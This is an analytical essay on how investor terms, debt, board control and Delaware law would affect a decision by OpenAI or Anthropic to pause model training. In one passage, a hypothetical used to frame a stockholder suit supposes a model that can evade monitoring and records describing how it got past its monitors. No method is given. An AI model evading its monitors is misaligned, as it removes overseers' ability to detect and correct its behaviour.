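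The court allowed most of the case to go ahead. It reasoned that directors owe their duties to stockholders as the company's residual owners, not to preferred holders as parties to a contract. A board may therefore decide that breaking a redemption promise and paying damages is better for the company than keeping the promise by depriving the business of money it needs. After a trial in 2020, the court found that the defendants had proved the redemptions fair. The 2017 ruling still means that a board that sells the company's businesses to fund a redemption may have to justify doing so.

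Both cases would help the paused lab in the earlier example. Its directors could pay what the lab could spare, keep enough for suppliers and staff, and refuse the rest until its finances improved. The redemption right would do more harm to a paused lab with profitable products and a large reserve, because its directors would struggle to argue that a payment endangered the company. Investors would then take the reserve that made a long pause possible.

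Because redemption rights are weak, investors sometimes ask for a penalty if the company doesn't pay. NVCA's footnote mentions two that can apply together while a redemption remains unpaid. Under these, the company gives the holders a one-year note for the amount, and the holders elect a majority of the board. Board control would matter far more to a pause than the note, since new directors could restart training. At OpenAI and Anthropic, it would conflict with the rights of the OpenAI Foundation and the LTBT to choose directors, and no such term is known at either company.

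### What creditors can enforce

A borrower must repay a loan when it is due, even if it has no surplus. If the borrower misses a payment, the lender can usually demand the whole loan at once (acceleration), sue, and seize any assets pledged as security. Three unpaid creditors can generally ask a US court to put a company into bankruptcy. An investor that holds a note instead of preferred stock therefore has a stronger claim to repayment.

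The same difference explains the one-year note in NVCA's penalty. Under Section 160, a note that a company issues to buy back its own shares remains valid if the company had enough surplus when it delivered the note, even if it later loses that surplus. An investor worried about a lab's finances would want to exchange its stock for a note early.

Investors in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round could ask for their money back if the company had not restructured within two years, according to press reports that month. The round, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Reuters had reported in September that the money would come as convertible notes and that the valuation depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the cap on investors' profits. Under those terms, if the change failed, the parties would renegotiate the price at which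 the notes converted, probably downwards.

The contracts are private, and the reports differ on whether the remedy was repayment, a lower price or a choice between them. The two-year deadline was October 2026. OpenAI met the condition by completing its recapitalization in October 2025, so the right should have ended then. The investors presumably hold ordinary preferred stock now.

Investors might not have demanded repayment even if OpenAI had missed the restructuring deadline. Their $6.6 billion bought about 4.2% of the company, which would have been worth about $21 billion at the $500 billion valuation of the 2025 employee share sale, before dilution by later rounds. They would have had little reason to give up that stake for a refund, although the valuation assumed that OpenAI would remove its profit cap. The threat of repayment would have been most serious if OpenAI had failed to restructure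 and its value had also fallen.

As with SoftBank's condition, the reported terms of the right did not mention training or releasing models. A pause in 2025 would have affected the right only by distracting OpenAI from the restructuring or by making investors more eager to leave.

### Amazon's and Google's notes

Amazon is still a creditor of Anthropic after the listing. Its convertible notes had a principal (the amount originally lent) of $6.2 billion and could convert into 1.84 billion shares of non-voting Class N stock, at an average of about $3.37 a share, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The conversion price depends on the year of the note, and is about $2.09 for notes bought in 2023 and $5.05 for those bought in 2024, according to *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026).

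Only about a sixth of those shares, 293 million, came from conversion at the listing, so Zinner's account, in which the notes converted then, is incomplete. A clause limits how many notes Amazon can convert while its stake is above 12%, and Amazon chose not to waive it. Amazon held 14.6% of the outstanding stock after the listing, so the cap must use a wider count of shares than those already issued. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, puts the stake at 23.6% if Amazon converted everything.

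The remaining notes became "rollover notes", which convert at the end of each quarter as room under the cap opens up. Anthropic must repay in cash any amount that has not converted by maturity. At the average price, their principal is about $5.2 billion.

At present Amazon would be much better off with shares than with that cash. Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares* gives a closing price of $110.76 in early December 2026, at which the shares behind the rollover notes were worth about $171 billion. Anthropic's stock would have to fall by about 97% before repayment became the better choice. Even then, the conversion terms would give Amazon some protection. The notes convert at the lowest of the fixed price, the offering price and a ten-day average of the market price, so below $3.37 Amazon would receive more shares for the same debt.

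The rollover notes therefore give Amazon almost no way to punish a pause. Even if Amazon could demand the full $5.2 billion principal immediately, it would be asking for only about 4% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of June, before its listing. Amazon can't sell its holding quickly either. Protos reports that agreements with the underwriters block any sale for 27 days after the pricing, then release 1.8% of the holding, and take up to 365 days to expire in full.

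The notes could make a pause look profitable in Anthropic's accounts, because Anthropic books any rise in their value as a loss and any fall as a gain. Hindustan Times lists charges on notes and similar instruments of $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024, $34.3 billion in 2025 and $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026. If a pause took the stock from $110.76 back to its $83 offering price, the liability would shrink by about $43 billion. Anthropic would report that as a gain, though it would receive no cash and its stockholders would be poorer.

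Google's earlier notes have converted into stock, according to Technopolis News. A March 2026 agreement allowed Google to provide up to $20 billion more through notes, or to use up to $10 billion of that amount to buy Class N shares at the listing price (NDTV Profit). Cape Fear Advisors found in the final prospectus that Google used the share option in full. That leaves up to $10 billion in notes, which matches Zinner's figure for Google's conditional funding. If Anthropic issued these notes during a pause, Google would become its creditor again. Several of the conversion prices in Anthropic's financing agreements are redacted.

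### Broadcom's notes for chip rent

The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent. An Anthropic subsidiary leases computing equipment built around Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and owes Broadcom a fee every quarter. Under the agreement, which took effect on 31 March 2026, the notes can cover only those fees, and Anthropic can never draw the money in cash.

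Rijo reports that the notes carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it, so the interest compounds. The higher rate is a real penalty, since thezvi puts the yield on Anthropic's existing junior debt at about 8.5%.

Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* gives the total commitment under the five-year lease as $125.2 billion, an average of about $6.3 billion a quarter. If Anthropic paid an average quarter's commitment entirely in notes, it would owe about $270 million more after a year at 13% than at 9%. If it left the notes unpaid for five years, the difference would grow to about $2.1 billion. The higher rate applies only to notes issued during the Breach Period, so a short breach would not raise the rate on the whole $42 billion.

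The name "Breach Period" suggests that the period begins when Anthropic breaks its obligations under the lease or the note agreement. Anthropic's warning to investors supports this reading. Reuters reports that certain payment or performance defaults could make a substantial part of the lease obligations due immediately and limit Anthropic's use of the notes to cover them. That a Breach Period starts with the same defaults is an inference, which can be checked against the definitions in the filed agreement.

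On that reading, a decision to stop training would not by itself start a Breach Period. Anthropic would keep the chips, and Broadcom would still receive its rent. Refusing delivery of equipment would be riskier, since a court could treat that as a failure to perform. A pause would most directly lead to a Breach Period if it left Anthropic unable to pay. A covenant to keep a minimum amount of cash or revenue, which is common in loans, could start one before Anthropic missed a payment, although no such covenant is publicly known here.

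Acceleration would hurt Anthropic more than the higher interest rate. Anthropic could lose the right to pay in notes just as years of rent fell due. It could also lose cash held in a restricted account that it set up for Broadcom's benefit in April. It could survive such a demand today, since its cash is about twice the total lease commitment. Its position would be weaker a few years into a pause, after it had spent much of that cash on other suppliers.

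Broadcom has reasons to be lenient. It expects Anthropic to be its largest computing customer in 2027, and it bought $1 billion of Anthropic's stock at the listing. But it may name a financing partner for the notes, and a bank or credit fund would have less reason to keep Anthropic as a customer. As of 1 October, Anthropic expected to issue no notes before its listing, and deliveries under the wider Broadcom arrangement start in 2027, so the threat is mainly in the future.

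Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley arranged $63 billion for a separate company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). About $43.5 billion of this is senior debt, and Broadcom has promised to support the lenders if the chips lose value. The lenders depend on Anthropic's rent, not its research, so they would have no reason to object to a pause as long as the rent was paid. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would share the losses and would have a strong reason to press Anthropic to resume payment.

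### How price protection works

Price protection, or anti-dilution protection, applies when a company sells new shares for less than an earlier preferred holder paid. The holder keeps the same number of preferred shares, but each one converts into more common stock. The usual version in US venture deals is the broad-based weighted average:

CP2 = CP1 × (A + B) / (A + C)

CP1 is the old conversion price, usually what the holder paid per share, and CP2 is the new one. A is the number of shares outstanding just before the sale, counting options and preferred stock as if their holders had exercised or converted them. B is the number of shares the new money would have bought at CP1. C is the number of shares the company actually issues.

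Suppose a lab has 900 million shares and a conversion price of $100, and a pause forces it to raise $10 billion at $50 a share. It issues 200 million shares, so C is 200 million. At $100 the same money would have bought 100 million, so B is 100 million. The new conversion price is $100 × (1,000 / 1,100), or $90.91. A holder of ten preferred shares can now convert them into eleven common shares instead of ten.

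The adjustment gives preferred holders more shares on conversion without bringing in money, so other owners' percentage stakes shrink. Suppose preferred holders paid $100 a share for 400 million of the 900 million shares, and founders, employees and other common holders own the rest. The table shows who would own the lab after the sale. A full ratchet, an older and harsher form of protection, lowers the conversion price to the new price, however few shares the company sells.

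| Owner after the sale | No protection | Weighted average | Full ratchet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier preferred holders | 36.4% | 38.6% | 53.3% |
| Founders, employees and other common holders | 45.5% | 43.9% | 33.3% |
| New investor | 18.2% | 17.5% | 13.3% |

At $50 a share, the lab is worth $55 billion after the sale. The weighted-average adjustment transfers about $1.2 billion to the preferred holders, nearly $0.9 billion of it from common holders and the rest from the new investor. A well-advised new investor would expect this and ask for a lower price, which would shift its share of the loss to the common holders.

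The preferred holders still recover only about 6% of the $20 billion their shares lost in value. A full ratchet would give them far more, but it could make the lab hard to rescue, since a new investor putting in $10 billion would own 13.3% of the company. Full ratchets are rare in US venture deals for this reason.

The definition of A also affects the result. If A counted only the 400 million preferred shares, the new price in the example would be $83.33. Broad counts are standard because they keep the adjustment small.

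In a very large lab, an emergency round may be too small to move the conversion price much. In the survival round described earlier, a lab with one billion shares raised $15 billion at $185 a share. The conversion price of the latest investors, who had paid $400, would fall only to about $384. Their 40 million shares would convert into about 1.7 million more shares than before, worth about $310 million. Holders who had paid $150 would get no extra shares, because the new price was above theirs. The ability to refuse consent to the round would give the latest investors far more influence than the formula.

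Some late investors also negotiate protection against a low listing price. The payments company Square had promised its last private investors a 20% gain on the $15.46 a share they paid. When it listed in 2015 at $9, it had to issue them extra stock worth about $93 million. No such term is publicly known at OpenAI, but if an investor held one, a pause that lowered the listing price could cost the other owners much more than the ordinary formula would.

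OpenAI's recent investors probably have weighted-average price protection, since it is standard and their preferred stock is still outstanding. It would apply only if OpenAI sold stock below the price they paid, so a pause that OpenAI funded from its own cash would not trigger it. Investors who bought in autumn 2026 at a $1.25 trillion valuation would benefit first. The conversion price of SoftBank's 2025 stock would not change until the valuation fell to around $300 billion. Anthropic's listing converted its preferred stock and ended any such protection there, so what remains is the clause in Amazon's notes.

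### When a liquidation preference matters

A liquidation preference applies only when someone buys the company or the company winds up, so an investor whose stake halves in value in a down round can't claim it.

The preference matters most to investors who bought late. Suppose early investors paid $10 billion for 20% of a lab, late investors paid $120 billion for 15% at an $800 billion valuation, and common holders own the other 65%. After a long pause, the lab accepts a takeover at $400 billion. Without preferences, the late investors would get $60 billion, the early investors $80 billion and the common holders $260 billion.

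With a 1x preference, the late investors take back their $120 billion. The early investors do better to convert to common stock and share the other $280 billion with the common holders. The early investors then get about $66 billion and the common holders about $214 billion. The late investors lose nothing even though the company halved in value, while the others together receive $60 billion less than they would have without the late investors' preference. A participating preference, which is less common, would let the late investors take their $120 billion and then a share of the rest.

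This protection can make preferred investors favour a sale over a risky recovery. In *In re Trados* (2013), directors appointed by venture investors approved the sale of a software company for $60 million. Managers received $7.8 million under a bonus plan, preferred holders received $52.2 million of their $57.9 million preference, and common holders received nothing. The Court of Chancery found that the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale, so the result was fair despite the directors' conflict of interest. Investors who had appointed a paused lab's directors might similarly push to sell the lab before it spent the money that covered their preference.

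Creditors are paid before preferred shareholders, so a liquidation preference gives investors less protection at a lab with large computing contracts. If the lab in the example failed owing suppliers and lenders $90 billion, and its assets sold for $100 billion, preferred holders who had invested $130 billion would share the remaining $10 billion. Suppliers would have to try to rent the computing capacity to someone else, which would reduce what they could claim, but probably by less if the failure had lowered demand for chips.

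OpenAI's preferred holders still have their preferences, but the board that the OpenAI Foundation elects would have to approve any sale. The preferences held by Anthropic's investors ended when the company listed.

### Which terms could punish a pause

A term punishes a pause if it takes money or control from the lab beyond what the lab loses by pausing. Broadcom's notes and lease contain the clearest such penalty now in force at either lab. But the higher interest and possible acceleration would follow from a default, and Anthropic could pause training for a long time without defaulting. Investors could use a redemption right to take part of a well-funded lab's reserve, but neither lab is known to have one in force. The October 2024 right could have forced OpenAI to repay $6.6 billion or accept a lower price if it failed to restructure, but it no longer applies.

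Price protection and liquidation preferences mostly protect investors against loss. They don't require the lab to pay out cash, and investors can't use them to order it to resume training. They might make late investors more tolerant of a pause, because those investors would recover part of any loss in value.

The cost of that protection still falls on people who can influence the decision to pause. When a pause leads to a down round, employees with common stock lose value from both the lower price and the adjustment. The OpenAI Foundation might too, unless its shares carry their own protection. It received about 26% of the company in the recapitalization and elects the directors who would order the pause.

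## Who elects the board and who can sue

Investors have no right to order a board to end a pause in training, but investors with enough votes could replace the directors with people who would end it.

### Directors whom investors choose

Under Delaware law, the stockholders who elect a director can usually remove that director at any time without giving a reason. Venture investors therefore bargain for board seats from their first investment. A young company might have one or two seats for investors, one or two for founders, and one for an outsider whom both sides accept. Later funding rounds can add investor seats until they form a majority. That majority could vote to end a pause in training or dismiss the chief executive, even if no contract mentions training.

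A board seat also gives an investor information. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that an investor is generally entitled to know what its representative on the board knows. An investor with a seat at a paused lab could see the test results behind the pause and learn how firmly each director supported it. That would help it estimate whether the board would give in if the investor refused to fund a rescue.

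The investor's director still owes duties to the company and all its stockholders, and directors who favour one group can be sued. In *In re Trados* (2013), an owner of about 5% of a software company's common stock sued over the company's $60 million sale, which left the common holders with nothing. After a trial, the Court of Chancery found that six of the seven directors had a conflict of interest. Three came from funds that held preferred stock, two were executives who received payments under the bonus plan, and one had close business ties to a fund.

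Because most of the directors had conflicts, the court did not defer to their judgment and required them to prove that the sale was entirely fair, in both process and price. Their process was poor, since they had no independent committee and did not separately consider the common holders. They still won, because Trados could not realistically have grown fast enough to repay the preferred stock, whose claim increased every year, so the common stock had no value before the sale.

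The common holders of a paused lab might have a better case. Suppose the lab receives a takeover offer of $130 billion. Its preferred holders have a liquidation preference of $120 billion and could convert their stock into half the company. If the board refuses the offer, the lab has a 40% chance of later being worth $400 billion and a 60% chance of being worth $50 billion.

| Average outcome, $ billion | Preferred holders | Common holders | Total |
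|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | 120 | 10 | 130 |
| Refuse and wait | 110 | 80 | 190 |

Waiting is better for the owners as a whole, but the preferred holders would rather sell. If directors from the investors' funds held a majority and approved the sale, they would have to prove that it was fair, as the Trados directors did. This would be much harder for them than it was in Trados because here the common stock has real value.

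Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets its investors choose most of the board. Anthropic's preferred stockholders elected one of seven directors, and that right presumably ended when their stock converted at the listing.

### The OpenAI Foundation's control

The rules for OpenAI's board come largely from the company's 2025 negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and her office treats "all of humanity" as the beneficiary of OpenAI's nonprofit. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state. Each agreed, on certain conditions, not to oppose OpenAI's recapitalization.

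California's conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. The OpenAI Foundation has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group, and can also remove them, as long as it holds its Class N stock. Delaware's list of commitments, in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), includes the same two powers.

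Both documents describe the power to appoint directors as the Foundation's alone, but neither describes the power to remove them that way. The memorandum also restricts new stock that can vote on the election of directors, with an exception for Class B common stock. This suggests that some Class B holders have some kind of vote, perhaps on removal, although the memorandum does not explain it. If other stockholders could remove a director, the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

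OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell the company or its material assets, change its stated mission or issue more Class N stock. An investor could not end a pause by arranging a takeover unless the Foundation agreed.

The Foundation's control could be weaker in practice because many of the same people sit on both boards. A director who opposed a pause might take part in the Foundation's decision on whether to remove them. The attorneys general addressed this only in part, by requiring at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of its safety committee, to be off OpenAI Group's board within a year of the recapitalization, a deadline that passed in October 2026. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in the duties they owe to each.

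The Foundation could also give up its Class N stock. The memorandum leaves this decision to the Foundation's board, but the Foundation must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control or to a charter change that removes its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum does not require the attorney general's permission, so an attorney general who objected would probably have to go to court.

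These terms remain in force, and an OpenAI listing would not end them. California's memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. Investors who cannot vote for directors could then influence the company's structure through the price they offered.

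### What OpenAI's safety committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not to OpenAI Group. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and receives all the information that the board's directors regularly receive. The committee can halt a model's release or require changes to reduce its risks, even when those risks are below the level at which OpenAI's own rules would block the release.

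The committee therefore has clear authority to delay a release, the mildest kind of pause. Its power over training is less clear. It reviews safety practices in both the development and deployment of models, and the memorandum gives it "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. But halting a release is the strongest measure that either document names. If the committee ordered OpenAI to stop a training run, the company could argue that the committee had exceeded its powers. The Foundation could settle the dispute by replacing directors.

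The committee's approval right depends on a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group, which must give California's attorney general copies of the contract and any material amendments. Section 122(18) of Delaware's corporation law supports such contracts.

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's charter also requires directors to consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Not For Private Gain's *November Update*, an assessment by campaigners who had opposed OpenAI's original plan, calls this a "critical foundational requirement".

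The charter forbids directors to consider profits on safety questions, so a stockholder who sued over a safety pause could not argue that they had given profits too little weight. The stockholder would have to argue that the pause was not really a safety decision. The charter's rule would clearly apply if the committee held back a model because it could help people attack power grids, but the ordinary duty to balance interests would probably apply if the board stopped training to save money and later described the decision as cautious.

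The rule does not always favour a pause, because directors can disagree about what the mission requires. According to Delaware's announcement, the mission includes the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. A director could argue that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals to fulfil it, which takes money. Commercial considerations could then influence a safety decision even though the charter excludes stockholders' financial interests.

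### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic decided that public benefit law did not give its directors enough reason to protect the public. According to the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the law lets directors balance public interests against stockholder value but does not make them directly accountable to anyone except stockholders. In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to elect some of its directors at first and a majority later.

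According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on LessWrong, an earlier charter set the latest date for the trust to gain its majority as 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, if that came first. Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates the actual majority to 14 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

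Now that Anthropic has listed, each class of its stock carries different voting rights. The trust holds the only Class T share, which has no economic value but generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders hold the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote, through a company called Founder LLC. The public's Class A shares carry most of the remaining votes. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which usually becomes Class A stock, and so gains a vote, if they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer.

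Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share is voted. Founder LLC keeps its voting power when Anthropic issues more stock, so public investors cannot outvote the founders, however many shares they buy.

According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust does not run the company, and the prospectus gives it no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If he refused to carry out a pause, the trust's directors could dismiss him by a board vote. If those directors supported him, the trust would first have to replace some of them.

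The trust's power also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the October filing, says Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the company's nominating and governance committee under this exemption. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, made up the board's safety and risk committee at that time.

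Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share will end. Anthropic's directors will then serve staggered three-year terms in three groups of similar size. Investors who wanted to change the directors they elect would have to wait until each group's term ends. The trust would still choose the majority of the board.

### How others can change or overrule the trust

Anthropic's lawyers designed the trust so that others could change it if it worked badly. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees could agree to changes with Anthropic's board or with stockholders. A large enough majority of stockholders could also make changes without the trustees. In June 2026, before the listing, Fortune described this power as a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of investors end the trust.

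The October prospectus described another way to overrule the trust, which according to thezvi Founder LLC and the holders of Class E stock can do together. Class E stock, which Anthropic issues to employees other than the founders, has no economic value, carries votes on only a few matters and expires with the Class F share. thezvi reports that employees receive votes almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity.

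The table lists the known ways to change the trust or get around it. Some come from documents that Anthropic replaced when it listed.

| Route | Who must agree | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the trust with the trustees' consent | Trustees and the board, or trustees and stockholders (Morley and colleagues) | Part of the 2023 design |
| Change or end the trust without the trustees | A supermajority of stockholders (Fortune) | In force in June 2026; the Class F and Class E vote may have replaced it |
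| Overrule the trust | Founder LLC and Class E holders (thezvi) | In the October prospectus; ends when the Class F share ends |
| Convert Class T stock into ordinary stock | The trust and supermajorities of several classes (loops) | In the September 2026 charter, which Anthropic has since replaced |
| Choose different trustees | The trustees themselves (loops) | Trustees serve one-year terms |

If the vote by founders and employees has replaced the investors' supermajority, outside investors have lost a possible way to end the trust. To end it, they would need to persuade at least four founders, and enough employees would also have to agree. A majority of both groups might be hard to assemble against a short pause backed by strong evidence, but a long pause that reduced the value of employees' stock could make this easier.

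The trust could also lose power through its own agreements. The September charter mentioned a voting agreement, and loops warned that it might bind the trust to appoint particular directors. Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its Class T share. According to The Standard, the company's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose, even if the new holder had no commitment to that purpose.

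### What a stockholder would have to prove

Suppose a listed PBC finds that its newest model can evade monitoring, and the board halts scaling for a year. The stock falls 30%. A pension fund that owns shares thinks the directors overreacted and wants to hold them liable in court.

The fund would probably first ask for the company's records under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. It would need a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, and some credible evidence for its suspicion. A fall in the stock after a decision the fund disliked would not be enough. A 2025 amendment generally limits such requests to formal records, such as board minutes and the materials directors received. The company can demand confidentiality, which would matter if the records described how a model got past its monitors.

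Under Section 367, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of a PBC's stock can sue to enforce its duty to balance interests. For a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's early December price of $110.76, the fund would need about 18,100 shares. Before the listing, it would have needed 2% of the company, worth about $19 billion at the May valuation. OpenAI is still private, so its stockholders need the full 2%, worth about $25 billion at its autumn valuation. Only a few investors, such as Microsoft, SoftBank and Amazon, could sue alone.

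The fund would claim that the pause harmed the company as a whole, so any damages would go to the company. Before bringing such a claim, a stockholder must ask the board to sue or show that at least half of the directors could not fairly decide whether to sue. Showing that would be difficult at Anthropic if most of the directors the trust chose had no personal stake in the pause.

If the case went ahead, the court would normally apply the business judgment rule, under which judges presume that directors acted in good faith, informed themselves and honestly believed they were serving the company. Section 365 gives PBC directors similar protection. They satisfy the balancing duty it sets out if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and do not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

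PBC law helps a board most when safety conflicts with profit. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Court of Chancery rejected a takeover defence that the directors of craigslist, an ordinary corporation, had adopted to protect its community culture. It held that directors of a for-profit company could not use such a defence to put culture ahead of stockholders' financial interests. An ordinary corporation's board can still pause for safety, since a dangerous product might ruin the company, but the decision would be easier to defend in court if the board could explain how it served stockholders in the long run. A PBC board can also justify a pause by its benefit to the public.

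If a board ordered a pause carelessly, its process would be the easiest part of the decision to challenge. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, grossly negligent for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting without properly studying the company's value. A board that called a year-long halt after a short phone call would take a similar risk. It would be much safer if its minutes showed that directors had read the test results, heard from people who disagreed, estimated the cost and set a date to review the decision.

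The fund could also claim that the directors had a conflict of interest. Under Section 365, owning the company's stock does not by itself create one, but a large stake in a rival lab that would gain from the pause might.

Even if the fund won, it might get little. Most Delaware charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. A judge would be very unlikely to order a lab to train a model, and a six-month pause would probably end before the trial. The lab would have to pay legal fees, its directors would have to spend time on the suit, and investors could use it to draw attention to their complaints.

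The fund might instead sue whoever chose the directors. In *In re Sears Hometown* (2024), the controlling stockholder, Edward Lampert, removed two directors and changed the bylaws to stop a plan to liquidate part of the company. The court held that a controlling stockholder may not use its votes to harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence, but it found that Lampert had sincerely tried to prevent a loss. If Anthropic's trust replaced directors to start a pause, or the founders overruled the trust to end one, investors could try a similar claim. The outcome would probably depend on whether the trust or the founders honestly believed they were protecting the company.

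### Suits over a failure to pause

Delaware law can also penalize directors who ignore danger. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products had killed three people. The plaintiff alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, the company's most important risk. Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two crashes of the 737 MAX, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

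These claims allege that directors acted in bad faith, so the usual protection from damages does not apply. They are hard to win, but a lab's directors would still face a greater risk of liability for ignoring a serious warning about a model than for making an informed decision to delay the model.

The public has no claim of its own under PBC law, because Section 365 gives directors no duty to the people the company affects. Anthropic's trust allows limited outside enforcement. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the company, or stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, could enforce the trust agreement. The right to make the trustees protect the public therefore belonged mostly to people with a financial interest in the company. OpenAI is subject to more public enforcement, since the attorneys general can act if its Foundation neglects its charitable purpose.

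### Claims after the shares are public

Under federal securities law, investors could sue over what a company told them even if its decision to pause was lawful. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares sold in Anthropic's offering sue if the prospectus contained a material error or left out something important that it had to include. They do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

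Section 11 damages depend on the $83 offering price, so buyers would generally have no loss to recover if the stock stayed above $83 after a pause. The price would have to fall about 25% from $110.76 before a claim had any value. Buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering, which becomes harder as insiders begin selling other shares on the market.

The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus would help it defend against such a claim. Anthropic warned that its governance could lead to decisions at odds with its financial interests, in the near term or over many years, and that this could reduce the value of the Class A stock, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic also warned it might delay or abandon opportunities because of its public purpose. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting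 rights*, which relays CNBC's account, notes Anthropic's warning that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other holders.

Anthropic's warnings would make it hard for a buyer to claim that nobody had mentioned the possibility of a costly pause. The warnings would protect the company less if it had already decided to pause when it issued them. In a 2023 case about Facebook, a federal appeals court held that a company could mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened.

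thezvi thought that the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety. If he is right, a long pause could surprise investors despite the warnings, and their lawyers would compare it with the company's more confident statements about growth.

Investors can also sue over later statements under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, but they must show that the speaker knew a statement was misleading or was reckless about it. If a lab pauses a training run in March and its chief financial officer tells analysts in April that the new model is on schedule, the lab could face a fraud claim even if the pause was sensible.

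Keeping quiet about a pause is less risky but not always lawful. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot bring a Rule 10b-5(b) claim over pure silence, only over silence that makes other statements misleading. Listed companies must still disclose known trends that are likely to have a material effect on their results, and the SEC can enforce that duty. A lab's staff would also have to avoid trading its stock while an important pause was secret. These rules give a listed lab good reason to announce a long pause promptly, although the announcement could lower the price of any shares the lab needed to sell.

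### How well the structures protect a pause

Supporters of these structures can point to the limits they place on investors' power. Even Anthropic's largest outside stockholders cannot elect a majority of the board, and public investors cannot outvote the founders on other matters. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints the directors, and the charter excludes stockholders' profits from consideration in safety decisions. Courts are also reluctant to question a careful board's decisions. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, investors asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, about the November 2023 dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, and he told them the same thing could not happen at Anthropic.

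Critics reply that the effect of formal powers depends on the people who hold them. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit company. His objection is about the Foundation's record before October 2025. The new terms make some of its powers more explicit, but its directors may still choose not to use them. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) also reported concerns among experts and advocates about the terms California accepted.

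*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online post from before Anthropic's listing, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule the trust on terms the company had not published. It also argued that even a trust with well-written documents would struggle to act against people with a lot of money at stake. Anthropic's filings for the listing partly address the complaint about secrecy, but the financial motives remain, and the filings show that founders and employees can overrule the trust.

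The founders have much to lose from a long pause. Anthropic's amended prospectus lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each of them, including some options. At $110.76 a share, each holding is worth about $27 billion. The Straits Times reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave each with about $5.4 billion. A founder might also want the charities to receive as much as possible. The same incentive may affect employees' Class E votes, because the people with the most votes have pledged the most stock and may care greatly about what it can pay for.

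The trustees have no such stake, but the people they choose may not put AI safety first. thezvi described the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Directors with experience in business or government could manage a company well through a pause, yet be slow to order one if the warning came from technical tests they found hard to judge.

Anthropic's structure should best protect a pause that its founders favour and its investors oppose, because the investors would have few votes and a lawsuit would be unlikely to stop the pause. The structure would offer less protection if the trust's directors wanted a pause and the founders did not. The directors could still order one, but the founders could ask employees to help overrule the trust, and the executives carrying out the order would include some of the founders who opposed it.

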